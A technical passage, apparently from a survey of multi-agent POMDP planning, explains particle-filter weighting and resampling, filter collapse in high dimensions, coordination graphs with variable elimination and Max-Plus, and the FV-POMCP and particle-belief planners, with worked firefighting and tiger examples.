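The correct belief is 0.970, and the error comes entirely from the uneven initial draw. A rejection filter would keep about three of the ten particles, and most or all of those would have the tiger on the left. The weighted filter keeps all ten and weights each in proportion to the probability that the rejection filter would keep it, so chance no longer decides which particles remain. In the tiger problem, this works for a team of any size. With 64 agents and 1,000 initial particles, the filter still has hundreds of particles on the correct side, no matter which agents mishear.

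In return, the planner must be able to compute $O(o\mid a,s')$, which a simulator alone doesn't provide.

### Effective sample size and resampling

Of the ten particles in the example, the six with the tiger on the right now count for very little. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, which for weights that add up to 1 is

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k^2}$$

The ESS would be 10 if all ten weights were 0.1, and 1 if one particle had all the weight. In the example, the squared weights add up to 0.2285, so the ESS is about 4.4, and the ten particles represent the belief about as well as 4.4 equally weighted ones would.

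Over many steps, the weight tends to collect on fewer and fewer particles, and the filter wastes computation on the rest. Resampling can correct this. The filter draws $K$ new particles from the old ones, with probabilities equal to their weights, and gives them all equal weight. Heavy particles get several copies and light ones tend to disappear. Galesloot and colleagues resample when the ESS falls below half the number of particles. The filter in the example would resample, because its ESS is 4.4 with ten particles.

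Each new particle then has the tiger on the left with probability 0.955, and all ten do with probability 0.63. If that happens, the filter assigns probability 1 to the tiger being on the left, and no later report can change this until an agent opens a door and the simulator places the tiger again. Resampling therefore evens out the weights but makes the particles less diverse. *Generative Model Proposal based Particle Filtering for Data Assimilation* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a single particle has all the weight and the filter makes $K$ copies of it. The copies soon spread out again if states change at random, as when a robot's wheels slip, but they stay identical if the state is fixed.

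These tools are often enough for a single robot. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) reports that many applications need around 1,000 particles for a useful approximation. The tiger problem needs fewer because it has only two states. In most team problems, however, the number of states grows with the size of the team.

### Where weighting also fails

In a simplified firefighting problem, each of $n$ houses is burning with probability 0.5, independently of the others. One agent at each house reports whether that house is burning, and the report is correct with probability 0.85. A particle specifies the condition of every house. Its weight is multiplied by 0.85 for each house where the particle agrees with the report and by 0.15 for each house where it doesn't.

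For a large sample, the ESS is roughly the number of particles times the square of the average likelihood, divided by the average squared likelihood. A single house contributes a factor of

$$\frac{0.5^2}{(0.85^2+0.15^2)/2}\approx0.671,$$

so $n$ houses reduce the ESS to about $0.671^n$ of the particles. Rejection keeps a fraction of $0.5^n$.

| Agents and houses | Survivors of rejection out of 1,000 | ESS of 1,000 weighted particles |
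|---|---|---|
| 2 | 250 | 450 |
| 10 | 1 | 19 |
| 64 | almost certainly none | 1 or 2 |

Weighting helps a lot with ten agents. With 64 agents, it still prevents literal deprivation, because some particle always has the highest weight, but that particle represents the true belief poorly. A typical state under the true belief agrees with about 54 of the 64 reports, while the best of 1,000 random particles agrees with about 45. By the same formula, the filter would need about 120 billion particles to reach an ESS of 1.

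Statisticians met this problem in weather forecasting, where a state may have millions of components. In *Curse-of-dimensionality revisited*, Bengtsson, Bickel and Li (2008) proved for a broad class of models that the largest weight tends to 1 as the system grows, unless the number of particles also grows very fast. *Obstacles to high-dimensional particle filtering* (2008) gives an example with 200 dimensions that needs at least $10^{11}$ particles. It finds that the required number grows exponentially with the variance of the log-likelihood, not with the number of dimensions as such. In the houses problem, each agent adds the same amount to this variance. *What the collapse of the ensemble Kalman filter tells us* (2015) likewise writes the variance as a sum with one term per observation.

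A large state space is therefore not enough to make a weighted filter collapse. *A Stable Particle Filter in High-Dimensions* (2014) notes that a filter can work even with infinitely many dimensions if the observations carry only a little information about them. The more a team's agents observe about a large state, the closer the problem comes to full observability, but the fewer of the predicted particles fit the observations.

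Exact observations are the limiting case. Suppose $n$ robots on a grid report their own squares without error, and each robot's move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves it where it is. A particle that starts with every robot on the correct square matches the next joint observation with probability $(0.9^2+0.1^2)^n=0.82^n$, which is 0.14 for ten robots and about three in a million for 64. Weighting doesn't help, because the likelihood is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. If the squares are the whole state, the problem is an MMDP and the planner can take the state from the reports. But if the state also includes terrain that no robot can sense, the planner still needs a filter, and nearly all its particles get a weight of zero.

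*Particle Filtering for a Class of State-Space Models* (2026) studies observations with little or no noise and finds that, for this reason, the standard weighted filter is useless in the noise-free limit. It instead samples only states that satisfy the observation. For the robots, this means copying the reported squares into every particle and sampling only the terrain. A particle's weight is then the probability of the observed moves given its terrain. *Generative Model Proposal based Particle Filtering for Data Assimilation* discusses the general principle of using the observation to draw the new states as well as to weight them. This reduces the imbalance between weights but doesn't remove it, since particles with different terrain may still differ widely in how well they explain the moves of 64 robots.

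### One filter per pair of agents

Galesloot and colleagues avoid the product of many likelihoods in another way. They use a coordination graph, where each edge joins two agents whose actions the planner values together, and give each edge $e$ its own weighted filter. Each particle is still a complete state, and the filter moves it with the full joint action but weights it only by what the two agents on that edge have observed.

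This requires an assumption. Given the new state and the joint action, the agents' observations must be independent:

$$O(o\mid a,s')=\prod_{i=1}^{n}O_i(o_i\mid a,s')$$

The likelihood for an edge is then the product of two factors. The assumption is false if, for example, a passing lorry can make two agents mishear at the same time. The state need not split into separate parts for the agents, and one agent's observation may depend on the whole state and on the other agents' actions.

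With two reports per filter, the loss of particles in one update no longer depends on the size of the team. In the houses problem, each filter's ESS falls to about 45% of its particles, whether there are two agents or 64. Galesloot and colleagues used only 20 particles per edge in their firefighting tests and 100 in their other problems. At 20 particles per edge, a line of 64 agents with an edge between neighbours has 63 filters and 1,260 particles in all.

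To start a simulation, the planner has to choose one of these filters. Each filter has a likelihood $\mathcal L_e$. It starts at 1, and each update multiplies it by the average probability that the filter's particles gave to the pair's reports. The planner picks a filter with probability proportional to $\mathcal L_e$ and then draws one of its particles by weight. Its belief is therefore a mixture:

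$$\bar b(s)=\sum_{e}\frac{\mathcal L_e}{\sum_{e'}\mathcal L_{e'}}\;\bar b_e(s)$$

Here $\bar b_e$ is the belief of the filter for edge $e$. Galesloot and colleagues use this rule because they think filters whose particles predicted the real observations well are probably the better approximations.

The mixture is biased however many particles it uses. Each filter approaches the distribution of the state given the joint actions and only two agents' observations, and averaging these distributions doesn't give the distribution given all the observations. Suppose ten agents in a line listen for the tiger, and all hear "left" except one in the middle. Seven of the nine edges join agents that both heard "left", and their filters have a belief of 0.970 that the tiger is on the left and a likelihood of 0.3725. The other two edges join agents that heard different sides, so their filters have a belief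 of 0.5 and a likelihood of 0.1275.

| How the team forms its belief | Probability that the tiger is on the left |
|---|---|
| Exact update with all ten reports | 0.999999 |
| Edge filters, chosen by likelihood | 0.928 |
| Edge filters, chosen with equal probability | 0.865 |

Choosing by likelihood improves on an equal choice here, but not because the filters that disagree are inaccurate. Their belief of 0.5 is exactly right for the two reports they use. The likelihood also reflects how clear the pair's evidence was. (The last row follows the unweighted version of the method. Amato and Oliehoek had mentioned separate filters but not how to combine them, and Galesloot and colleagues assumed an equal choice when they implemented it.)

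The bias can be larger if the agents observe different things. In the houses problem, only the filters for an agent's own edges use its report. If an agent in the middle of a line of ten reports a fire, two of the nine filters give that fire a probability of 0.85 and the other seven stay at 0.5, so the mixture gives 0.58. With 64 agents it gives 0.51. Some filters in the ensemble contain the information about each house, but most simulations start from a particle whose filter doesn't. In the full benchmark the loss is probably smaller, because every filter can use where the agents have been fighting fires to predict the fire levels. In Galesloot and colleagues' tests, planners that used the ensemble still coped with 64 agents.

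How much such a bias matters depends on the decision. Beliefs of 0.93 and 0.999999 lead to the same joint action if the penalty for a mistake is small, and to different ones if it is large. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from comparing ways to condense a particle belief into a list of numbers for a learned policy. Across eight single-agent tasks, the summaries that best allowed the belief to be reconstructed did not necessarily lead to the best decisions.

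### Computing part of the belief exactly

The per-edge filters discard information to keep the weights even. In some problems, the planner can keep all the information and sample less. In the houses problem, where 120 billion particles could not approximate the belief, the planner can represent it exactly without sampling. Because the houses are independent, it can store one probability per house, 64 in total, and update each by Bayes' rule.

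Real problems rarely have this form throughout, but often part of the state does once the rest is known. In *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs*, Lee, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) plan for a robot that searches a building for victims while mapping it and working out its own position. Each particle contains one guess at the robot's path. Given that path, the filter computes a probability distribution for each landmark's position and the probability that each room contains a victim, instead of sampling landmark positions and room contents.

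Ten such particles estimated the positions more accurately than 10,000 ordinary ones. Each takes longer to update, but the filter needs so few that it saves time overall. The planner also averages over the computed distributions during its search, which makes the simulated rewards less variable. With 100 simulations per step, it collected about as much reward as a standard planner with 1,500.

Existing accuracy guarantees for particle planners can be misleading. Lee and colleagues point out that some hold regardless of the number of dimensions, but only if the weights stay within fixed bounds, which is hard to ensure when a state has many components. Their method works only if averages are easy to compute for part of the state. They give a map made of many small cells as a counterexample, because a laser reading depends jointly on all the cells along the beam, even though each cell is simple.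 A team faces the same obstacle if fires spread between houses, because the conditions of neighbouring houses then depend on each other.

### Observations that never repeat

Counting matches works only if the same observation can occur more than once, which it can't in Corso and colleagues' mining problem. A company has to decide whether to exploit a deposit, and the hidden state is a map of 32 by 32 cells, each with a concentration of ore. Drilling reveals a cell's exact concentration, which is a real number. No map sampled in advance will match it exactly, so rejection discards every map and every weight is zero.

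The planner can treat the measurement as noisy and give a map more weight the closer its value is to the measured one. This introduces a bias that depends on the assumed noise. If the planner assumes a lot of noise, it keeps maps that contradict the drilling results, and if it assumes very little, it soon has hardly any particles left. Corso and colleagues instead trained neural networks on examples from random drilling to generate maps directly from the drilling results. Such a network can generate as many new maps as the planner wants, without relying on a shrinking set of particles. The networks gave more accurate beliefs than the particle filters, and diffusion networks, which turn random noise into a map in many small steps, also led to much better plans. But diffusion networks are slow, because each sample typically takes between 100 and 1,000 passes through the network.

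Camera images also never repeat, and in their case nobody can write down the observation function either. To weight a particle, the planner would need the probability of this exact picture, with its particular shadows and raindrops, in each state. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, reverse the question and train an image classifier to give the probability of each state for a picture. Bayes' rule connects the two:

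$$\Pr(\text{image}\mid s)=\frac{\Pr(s\mid\text{image})\,\Pr(\text{image})}{\Pr(s)}$$

The probability of the image is the same for every state, so it cancels when the filter normalises the belief. The classifier's output, divided by how common each state was in its training data, can then replace the likelihood. If the classifier is exact, the result is the ordinary belief update.

Classifiers make mistakes, especially on blurred or darkened pictures, and may be very confident when they do, so Schäfers and colleagues also estimate how uncertain the classifier is about each picture. Their planner either ignores a picture whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold or reduces the picture's influence on the belief. They combined the method with POMCP and with HSVI, an offline planner, and tested it on single-agent problems with few states and actions. The HSVI version was competitive with the best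 existing methods for visual problems, particularly on corrupted images. For a team with one camera per robot, a planner could multiply the evidence from all the pictures only if the pictures were independent given the state. The per-edge filters make the same assumption.

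## Valuing joint actions by small groups of agents

Even with good particles, the search still has to choose among the joint actions. Plain POMCP values each joint action separately, so simulating one gives no information about the others, and UCB1 tries every joint action at a node once before repeating any. Ten firefighters with three actions each have 59,049 joint actions, so if the planner has time for only 10,000 simulations, each simulation starts with a joint action that the search has not tried before. The planner then picks the joint action whose single simulation had the highest return, which may just reflect lucky random choices later in the rollout.

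That many trials would be necessary if every joint action had an unrelated effect, but Amato and Oliehoek point out that the effects are often more regular. In the firefighting problem, the reward depends only on how much water each house receives. Two joint actions that send the same agents to the second house therefore provide the same evidence about that house, whatever the other agents do.

A planner could also use progressive widening, which starts with a few joint actions at each node and adds more as visits accumulate. But the planner would still have to find the right joint action among exponentially many, because progressive widening doesn't use the results of one joint action to value another. *NonZero* makes a similar objection to sampling joint actions at random, which often misses the best ones when they are rare.

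### A sum of small tables

Guestrin and colleagues introduced the coordination graph for teams that see the state. Each edge $e$ joins two agents and has a small table $Q_e$ with one entry for each local action $a_e$, which is the part of the joint action that belongs to the agents on that edge. The value of a joint action is the sum of the matching entries:

$$Q(a)\approx\sum_e Q_e(a_e)$$

For example, suppose three firefighters stand in a line between four houses. Agent 1 is between houses 1 and 2, agent 2 between houses 2 and 3, and agent 3 between houses 3 and 4. Each goes to the house on its left or the one on its right. Fighting the fire at house 1 is worth 2, and at house 4 it is worth 3. House 2 has a large fire, which is worth 3 to fight with one agent and 10 with two. House 3 is worth 6 with one agent and 7 with two. One table can cover houses 1 and 2, and the other houses 3 and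 4:

| Houses 1 and 2 | Agent 2 goes left | Agent 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 goes left | 5 | 2 |
| Agent 1 goes right | 10 | 3 |

| Houses 3 and 4 | Agent 3 goes left | Agent 3 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 goes left | 6 | 3 |
| Agent 2 goes right | 7 | 9 |

The highest entries are 10 and 9, but the team can't have both, because agent 2 would have to go left for one and right for the other. The planner therefore can't maximise each table separately.

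With three agents, the tables have eight entries in total, as many as there are joint actions, so they save nothing. A line of 64 such agents has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ joint actions, but its 63 tables have only 252 entries in total.

Not every problem fits into pairs. If a beam is so heavy that three agents have to lift it together, no sum of pair tables gives a reward to all three lifting and nothing to any two. The planner then needs a table for a group of three, and tables grow exponentially with the size of the group. *NonZero* argues that sums of this kind, and some more flexible combinations, can't capture the interactions in complex team tasks. (The formulas below also allow larger groups, so $e$ may stand for any group of agents that share a table.)

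### Variable elimination

Variable elimination removes one agent at a time and is guaranteed to find the best joint action. In the example, it can start with agent 1, which appears only in the first table. Agent 1 does best to go right whatever agent 2 does, for a value of 10 if agent 2 goes left and 3 if agent 2 goes right. The algorithm records this choice and replaces the first table with those two values. It then removes agent 3 in the same way. Agent 3 does best to match agent 2, for 6 if both go left and 9 if both go right.

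Only agent 2 remains. Going left gives $10+6=16$ and going right gives $3+9=12$, so it goes left. The algorithm then works backwards through the recorded answers to get right for agent 1 and left for agent 3. The best joint action is ⟨right, left, left⟩, with a value of 16.

The order of removal doesn't affect the answer, but it can affect the amount of computation. If the algorithm had removed agent 2 first, agent 2's best choice would have depended on both other agents, and the new table would have linked agents 1 and 3, which had no edge between them. The effect is much larger in a star, where one central agent has an edge to each of nine others. With three actions per agent, removing the central agent first creates a table with $3^9=19{,}683$ entries, whereas removing the outer agents first never creates a table with more than three entries.

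If no agent has more than $w$ neighbours when the algorithm removes it, and each has $d$ actions, the algorithm compares at most about $n\,d^{w+1}$ combinations. The smallest possible $w$ for a graph is its induced width. This is 1 for a line of any length, so the number of combinations grows only in proportion to the number of agents. If every agent has an edge to every other, the algorithm is no better than comparing all the joint actions. Finding the best order is NP-complete, but *Collaborative Multiagent Reinforcement Learning by Payoff Propagation* (Kok and Vlassis, 2006) recommends removing the agent with the fewest neighbours first.

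### Max-Plus

Max-Plus keeps the graph as it is and sends messages along its edges. A message from agent $i$ to its neighbour $j$ is a list with one number for each action of $j$. It estimates the most that $i$ and the agents behind it can contribute if $j$ takes that action:

$$\mu_{i\to j}(y)=\max_{x\in A_i}\Big(Q_{ij}(x,y)+\sum_{k\ne j}\mu_{k\to i}(x)\Big)$$

Here $x$ is an action of agent $i$, $y$ is an action of agent $j$, and the sum covers every neighbour $k$ of $i$ except $j$. All messages start at zero, and the agents recompute them in rounds until they stop changing. In the example they settle at these values:

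| Message | If the receiver goes left | If the receiver goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 to agent 2 | 10 | 3 |
| Agent 3 to agent 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Agent 2 to agent 1 | 11 | 16 |
| Agent 2 to agent 3 | 16 | 13 |

Each agent adds up its incoming messages and picks the action with the highest total. Agent 1 compares 11 with 16 and goes right. Agent 2 compares $10+6$ with $3+9$ and goes left, and agent 3 compares 16 with 13 and goes left. This is the same joint action as before. On any graph without cycles, the messages stop changing after finitely many rounds, and each total then equals the highest value the team can reach if that agent takes that action. If several joint actions are equally good, the agents must also tell each other how they break the tie.

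A graph with cycles has no such guarantee, because an agent's own message can come back to it and be treated as new evidence. Suppose three agents each choose red or blue. The team earns 5 for each pair that chooses different colours, and 1 more if agent 1 chooses red. The best total is 11, for example with ⟨red, blue, blue⟩. If all the agents send their messages at the same time, they find this joint action after the first round. By the third round, agent 1 has switched to blue and the others are indifferent, so if both happen to pick blue, the team earns nothing. After the fourth round, they choose ⟨blue, red, red⟩, worth 10. After the sixth, every message gives red and blue equal value, as at the start, and the sequence repeats forever.

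Kok and Vlassis subtract the average from each message, which stops the numbers from growing with every trip around a cycle. They also compute the real value of the current joint action from time to time and remember the best joint action found so far. In the colour example, the planner would then keep the joint action worth 11 from the first round. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses damping, which mixes each new message with the previous one but doesn't guarantee convergence in general. Even when the messages converge, the resulting choice may be poor. If the three agents in the example average each new message equally with the old one, their messages converge to values that leave all three indifferent between red and blue.

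To compare the two algorithms, Kok and Vlassis generated 3,000 random graphs of 15 agents with five actions each, which gives about 30 billion joint actions. Elimination was faster when the agents had fewer than about 2.5 neighbours on average. With five neighbours, elimination took 23.8 seconds and Max-Plus took 10 milliseconds. With ten actions per agent, the times were 340 seconds and 32 milliseconds, excluding from the elimination time the many graphs on which it ran out of memory. Basic Max-Plus came close to the optimum on sparse graphs but did worse on dense ones. A version that stored the best joint action found so far came close to the optimum on all the graphs.

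A tree search needs such a maximisation at every node a simulation visits. With 1,000 simulations of ten steps each, one decision could require 10,000 maximisations. These would take almost three days at 23.8 seconds each, and less than two minutes at 10 milliseconds each. *Scalable Anytime Planning for Multi-Agent MDPs* (Choudhury, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) gives a further reason to prefer Max-Plus, which is that it can stop after any round and return a joint action, whereas elimination has none to return until it finishes. Because Max-Plus never adds edges, it also suits graphs that change with the state, such as one that joins any two drones close together.

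The choice of algorithm can affect the quality of the results even when speed doesn't matter. Galesloot and colleagues found that elimination gave better results on two of their three benchmarks, but Max-Plus got a much higher reward on the third, firefighting. This is surprising because their firefighters stand in a line, where both algorithms should find the same maximum. Ties may be part of the reason, since many joint actions have equal scores at a node with few visits, and the two algorithms may break ties differently.

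### Learning the tables during the search

Both algorithms need the tables as input, but a planner with a simulator doesn't have them. The simulator returns one reward for the whole team, with no indication of which agents earned it. In Kok and Vlassis's learning method, each agent receives its own reward, which makes it much easier to fill in a table for each edge.

FV-POMCP (factored-value POMCP), which Amato and Oliehoek published in 2015, works with the team's total alone. For each local action, it records the average total return of all the simulations in which the group took that action:

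$$\hat Q_e(a_e)=\mathbb{E}\big[Q(a)\mid a_e\big]$$

In the three-agent example, the entry for agents 1 and 2 both going to house 2 is the average return over all simulations in which they did so, wherever agent 3 went. Amato and Oliehoek call each such average an expert, and their method a mixture of experts. The planner adds up the averages for all the groups and picks the joint action with the highest sum. The sum is a poor estimate of the team's return, because every group's average already includes the other groups' contributions, but the planner only needs the best joint action to have the highest sum.

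During the search, each local action also has its own exploration bonus. At a node for the history $h$, the search picks the joint action that maximises

$$\sum_e\left(\hat Q_e(h,a_e)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln (N(h)+1)}{N(h,a_e)}}\right)$$

This is again a sum of small tables, so variable elimination can maximise it. Ten firefighters in a line with three actions each form nine pairs with nine local actions each, so the search keeps 81 averages instead of one for each of the 59,049 joint actions. Every simulation updates nine of them. After 10,000 simulations, the search has tried each local action at the root about 1,100 times on average, while plain POMCP would have tried about one joint action in six, once each.

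The designer has to choose the groups. FV-POMCP can run with any choice, and the model need not split into parts, but a poor choice makes the ranking less reliable.

The sum of bonuses is not the bonus that UCB1 would give the joint action. If the search has often sent agent 1 right with agent 2 left, and agent 2 left with agent 3 left, it gives ⟨right, left, left⟩ a small bonus even if it has never tried all three together. The search then needs fewer simulations when the value is a sum over pairs, but otherwise it may never try a combination that works only as a whole. Choudhury and colleagues note that no exact split of the bonus exists, so they treat the bonuses in their own planner as heuristics too. In Max-Plus, if every message includes a bonus, the bonuses accumulate as the messages go round a cycle. After twelve rounds on a triangle, a message has collected each edge's bonus four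 times. Choudhury and colleagues therefore add bonuses only after the last round.

### Factored statistics and factored trees

The averages above help with the number of joint actions but not with the number of joint observations. If the ten firefighters each see flames or no flames, there are 1,024 joint observations. Even if 5,000 simulations began with the same joint action, they would spread over as many as 1,024 nodes, with about five visits each. Only one of FV-POMCP's two variants addresses the number of joint observations.

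The factored-statistics variant keeps POMCP's single tree, in which each node stands for a joint history. It changes only the averages stored at each node, keeping one per local action instead of one per joint action. This addresses the number of joint actions but not the number of joint observations.

Factored trees address both by growing a separate tree for each group. A node in a group's tree stands for a local history $h_e$, the sequence of actions and observations of only that group's members. Suppose the three firefighters take the joint action ⟨right, left, left⟩ and observe ⟨flames, none, flames⟩. In the tree for agents 1 and 2, the simulation moves to the node for "right, left; flames, none". In the tree for agents 2 and 3, it moves to the node for "left, left; none, flames". Another simulation that differs only in what agent 3 observes reaches the same node in the tree for agents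 1 and 2 and adds to the same averages, whereas in a single tree for all three agents it would reach a different node.

The simulation still covers the whole team. The search chooses a joint action by adding up the scores from all the trees, and the simulator applies that action to a complete state. Every tree receives the same total return.

| With ten firefighters | Plain POMCP | Factored statistics | Factored trees |
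|---|---|---|---|
| Number of trees | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| What a node stands for | A joint history | A joint history | A local history |
| Averages per node | 59,049 | 81 | 9 |
| Possible branches one step below a node | 60 million | 60 million | 36 |
| Bottleneck addressed | Neither | Joint actions | Joint actions and joint observations |

Factored trees need fewer simulations than factored statistics because many simulations update the same nodes, though each simulation is no faster. The search can therefore go deeper, and the node for a group's actual observation is more likely to exist already and contain particles.

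### When the averages point to the wrong joint action

Since each group's average includes what the other groups earned, it can give a group credit or blame for something it didn't do. Amato and Oliehoek analyse this for a single decision whose true value is a sum of tables plus random noise with mean zero. Let $\pi$ be the distribution from which the search draws joint actions. As the number of simulations grows, the sum of the averages approaches $Q(a)+B(a)$, where the bias is

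$$B(a)=\sum_{e}\sum_{e'\ne e}\sum_{a_{e'\setminus e}}\pi(a_{e'\setminus e}\mid a_e)\,Q_{e'}(a_{e'\setminus e},a_{e'\cap e})$$

The symbol $e'\cap e$ denotes the agents in both groups, and $e'\setminus e$ those only in $e'$. In words, each group's average also includes the average contribution of every other group, computed over the simulations in which the first group took this local action. A bias can change which joint action ranks highest only if it differs between joint actions.

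In the firefighting example, suppose the search tries all eight joint actions equally often. The two groups share agent 2, so the bias depends on where agent 2 goes. It is 12 if agent 2 goes left and 10.5 if agent 2 goes right. This happens to favour the best joint action, so its estimated lead is larger than its true lead.

Now change one number. Suppose agent 2 is likely to be injured at house 2 when agent 1 goes to house 1, so that this entry in the first table is −8 instead of 5. The best joint action and its value stay the same, because it sends both agents to house 2. But the average return of simulations in which agent 2 goes left is now much lower:

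| Joint action | True value | Bias | Sum of the averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original table: ⟨right, left, left⟩ | 16 | 12 | 28 |
| Original table: ⟨right, right, right⟩ | 12 | 10.5 | 22.5 |
| Changed table: ⟨right, left, left⟩ | 16 | 5.5 | 21.5 |
| Changed table: ⟨right, right, right⟩ | 12 | 10.5 | 22.5 |

With the changed table, the planner picks ⟨right, right, right⟩ and loses 4, and more simulations of the same kind won't correct this choice. The average for agents 2 and 3 makes going left look bad for agent 2 because it includes simulations where the mistake was agent 1's.

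The bias also depends on how often the search tries each action. If agent 1 goes right in 90% of the simulations instead of half, the two sums become 28.7 and 22.9, and the planner picks the best joint action again. UCB1 may help because it shifts the simulations towards actions that have done well, but it may also settle on the wrong ones early.

Amato and Oliehoek prove that, given enough simulations, the method finds the best joint action if no agent belongs to more than one group and the search chooses each group's action independently of the others'. The bias is then the same for every joint action. If the choices are not independent, the planner can rank a group's actions wrongly even when no groups share an agent. Suppose one group's actions are worth 1 and 2, and another's are worth 0 and 10. If the search always combines the 1 with the 10 and the 2 with the 0, the average returns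 are 11 and 2, so the first group's worse action looks better.

For overlapping groups, they prove a weaker result. It again assumes that the choices of agents outside a group don't depend on the group's action. The planner's choice is then within $\varepsilon$ of the best value if, for every pair of overlapping groups and any two actions $a_{e'\cap e}$ and $a'_{e'\cap e}$ of the agents they share,

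$$Q_{e'}(a_{e'\setminus e},a_{e'\cap e})-Q_{e'}(a_{e'\setminus e},a'_{e'\cap e})\le\frac{\varepsilon}{|E|\,|\mathcal N(e)|\,|A_{e'\setminus e}|\,\pi(a_{e'\setminus e})}$$

The denominator is the product of the number of groups, the number of groups that overlap with $e$, the number of local actions open to the agents only in $e'$, and the probability that the search picks the local action in question. The condition requires that an agent in two groups not make too much difference to either. In the original firefighting example, agent 2 can change an entry by as much as 7, from 3 to 10. The formula then gives an $\varepsilon$ of 14, which is uninformative because even the worst joint action is only 8 below the best. The theorem is more informative when groups interact weakly.

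These results cover a single decision. The same guarantees would extend to a sequence of decisions if the search chose each group's action independently, but Amato and Oliehoek can't show that UCB1 does this, though they expect it to come close. In a longer problem, the value may also no longer be a sum over the original groups. For example, a fire that agent 1 fails to put out can spread from house to house until it reaches agent 3. Even if fires didn't spread, one pair's next action may depend on what another pair has seen, because the agents share their observations.

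### Why factored trees may diverge

Another problem with factored trees is that a local history doesn't determine the belief. A joint history does, because it contains everything the team has done and observed. A local history leaves out some of the actions and observations that the future depends on, so it is not Markov.

When agents 1 and 2 have both gone to house 2 and seen no flames, the return from that node also depends on the fires at houses 3 and 4, and so on where agent 3 went earlier. In the first simulations, agent 3 moves more or less at random. Later, the search sends it to whichever house seems best. Agents 1 and 2 have the same local history in both cases, but the distribution of fires at houses 3 and 4 is different, so the node's average return changes. That change can affect which joint actions the search chooses, which changes the distribution again.

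In POMCP's single tree, the returns from a node change during the search only because the team's later choices change, while in a factored tree they also depend on the earlier choices. Amato and Oliehoek conclude that factored trees may diverge, meaning the estimates never settle. Their proof sets the exploration constant $c$ to zero, which makes the method a case of a learning procedure that Fairbank and Alonso had already shown can diverge. Galesloot and colleagues add that the search uses a positive $c$, and that the effect of the exploration bonus on convergence is unclear. Amato and Oliehoek don't regard the result as a reason to avoid the method, since other techniques that can diverge, such as learning with neural networks, often work well in practice.

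This problem comes from the hidden state. If every agent sees the state, the planner can store each group's averages by the full state, which is Markov, and has no need of local histories. It still has the bias from overlapping groups, since that arises even in a single decision with nothing hidden. (A planner that gave each group only its own part of a visible state would bring the problem back.)

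### Firefighting and sensor grids

Amato and Oliehoek tested both variants against plain POMCP and random actions. In their version of the firefighting problem, each house has one of three fire levels, and new fires can start anywhere with a small probability. The agents stand in a line, and each pair of neighbours forms a group. Each run lasts ten steps.

In the sensor problem, agents along two sides of a grid track a moving target. Each can use a weak sensor, use a stronger one that takes more energy, or do nothing, and the team earns more if two agents detect the target at once. The groups are larger here, each consisting of all the agents along one side and one agent from the other, so with eight agents there are four groups of five.

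| Problem | States | Joint actions | Joint observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighting, 4 agents | 243 | 81 | 16 |
| Firefighting, 10 agents | 177,147 | 59,049 | 1,024 |
| Sensor grid, 4 agents | 4 | 81 | 16 |
| Sensor grid, 8 agents | 16 | 6,561 | 256 |

With four firefighters, plain POMCP does badly when it runs few simulations but beats both factored variants when it runs many. There are only 81 joint actions, so with enough simulations it can estimate the value of each one without bias. Factored trees find a good plan with very few simulations and then level off, because more simulations don't remove the error from using local histories and sums of averages. Factored statistics also start well and eventually come close to plain POMCP.

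With ten firefighters, plain POMCP does only slightly better than random actions. Factored trees do very well with few simulations, and factored statistics reach a similar level with more. Comparing the methods by number of simulations probably understates the advantage of the factored ones, since plain POMCP must also scan the scores of all 59,049 joint actions at every node it visits.

The sensor problem has few states and is hard mainly because it has many joint actions and observations. Both variants earned much more reward than plain POMCP with the simulations available, and plain POMCP took over ten minutes for one run with 10,000 simulations per step. But factored trees levelled off at a poor plan. Amato and Oliehoek explain that a group's local history no longer contains the target's previous position, which other agents may have detected. The moving target matters to every group,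 so ignoring the others' observations does more harm than in firefighting, where a pair of neighbours sees most of what matters to its own decision.

They also tested the planners on four-agent problems in which the team had only a poor estimate of how reliable its sensors were. The planner treats the unknown probabilities as part of the hidden state and learns about them as it acts. Plain POMCP did worse on firefighting than both factored statistics and factored trees. Factored trees did better than factored statistics in runs of 50 steps, but factored statistics did better in runs of ten steps once they had enough simulations.

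Anyone repeating these experiments has to fill in some details. Each firefighter has three actions but only two houses to go to, and Amato and Oliehoek don't specify the third action. Galesloot and colleagues left it out, so their ten-agent version has 1,024 joint actions instead of 59,049, and scores from the two versions aren't comparable. They also found that the published pseudocode for factored trees performs a rollout every time and never continues down the trees. In their version, a simulation switches to a rollout only when at least one of the trees has no node for its group's local history.

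## Searching over particle beliefs, and how many-agent planners compare

FV-POMCP still simulates one state at a time, and its single-tree variant needs a branch for every joint observation. With 64 firefighters, two simulations would rarely reach the same node below the root. A planner can avoid those branches by simulating a set of weighted particles instead of a single state.

Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) developed this idea for one agent in *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs* and called their planner Sparse-PFT (sparse particle filter tree). Galesloot and colleagues extended it to teams.

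### The particle-belief MMDP

Exact beliefs take too long to update in large problems, so the particle-belief MMDP replaces each belief in the belief MDP with a set of $C$ weighted particles:

$$\tilde b=\{(s_1,w_1),\dots,(s_C,w_C)\}$$

These particle sets are the states of the new model. Its actions are the team's joint actions, and its reward is the weighted average over the particles:

$$\rho(\tilde b,a)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,R(s_k,a)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

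The probability of moving from one particle set to another is hard to compute but easy to sample. To simulate a joint action $a$, the planner does the following:

1. Draw one particle by weight, run the simulator on it with $a$, and keep only the joint observation $o$.
2. Run the simulator on each of the $C$ particles with $a$, and keep the next states and rewards.
3. Multiply each particle's weight by $O(o\mid a,s')$, where $s'$ is its next state.
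4. Return the new particle set and the weighted average of the rewards.

The planner can always observe the current particle set, so this model has no hidden state and UCT can run on it. But each simulated step takes about $C$ times as much computation as in POMCP, and the planner needs $O$, as any weighted filter does.

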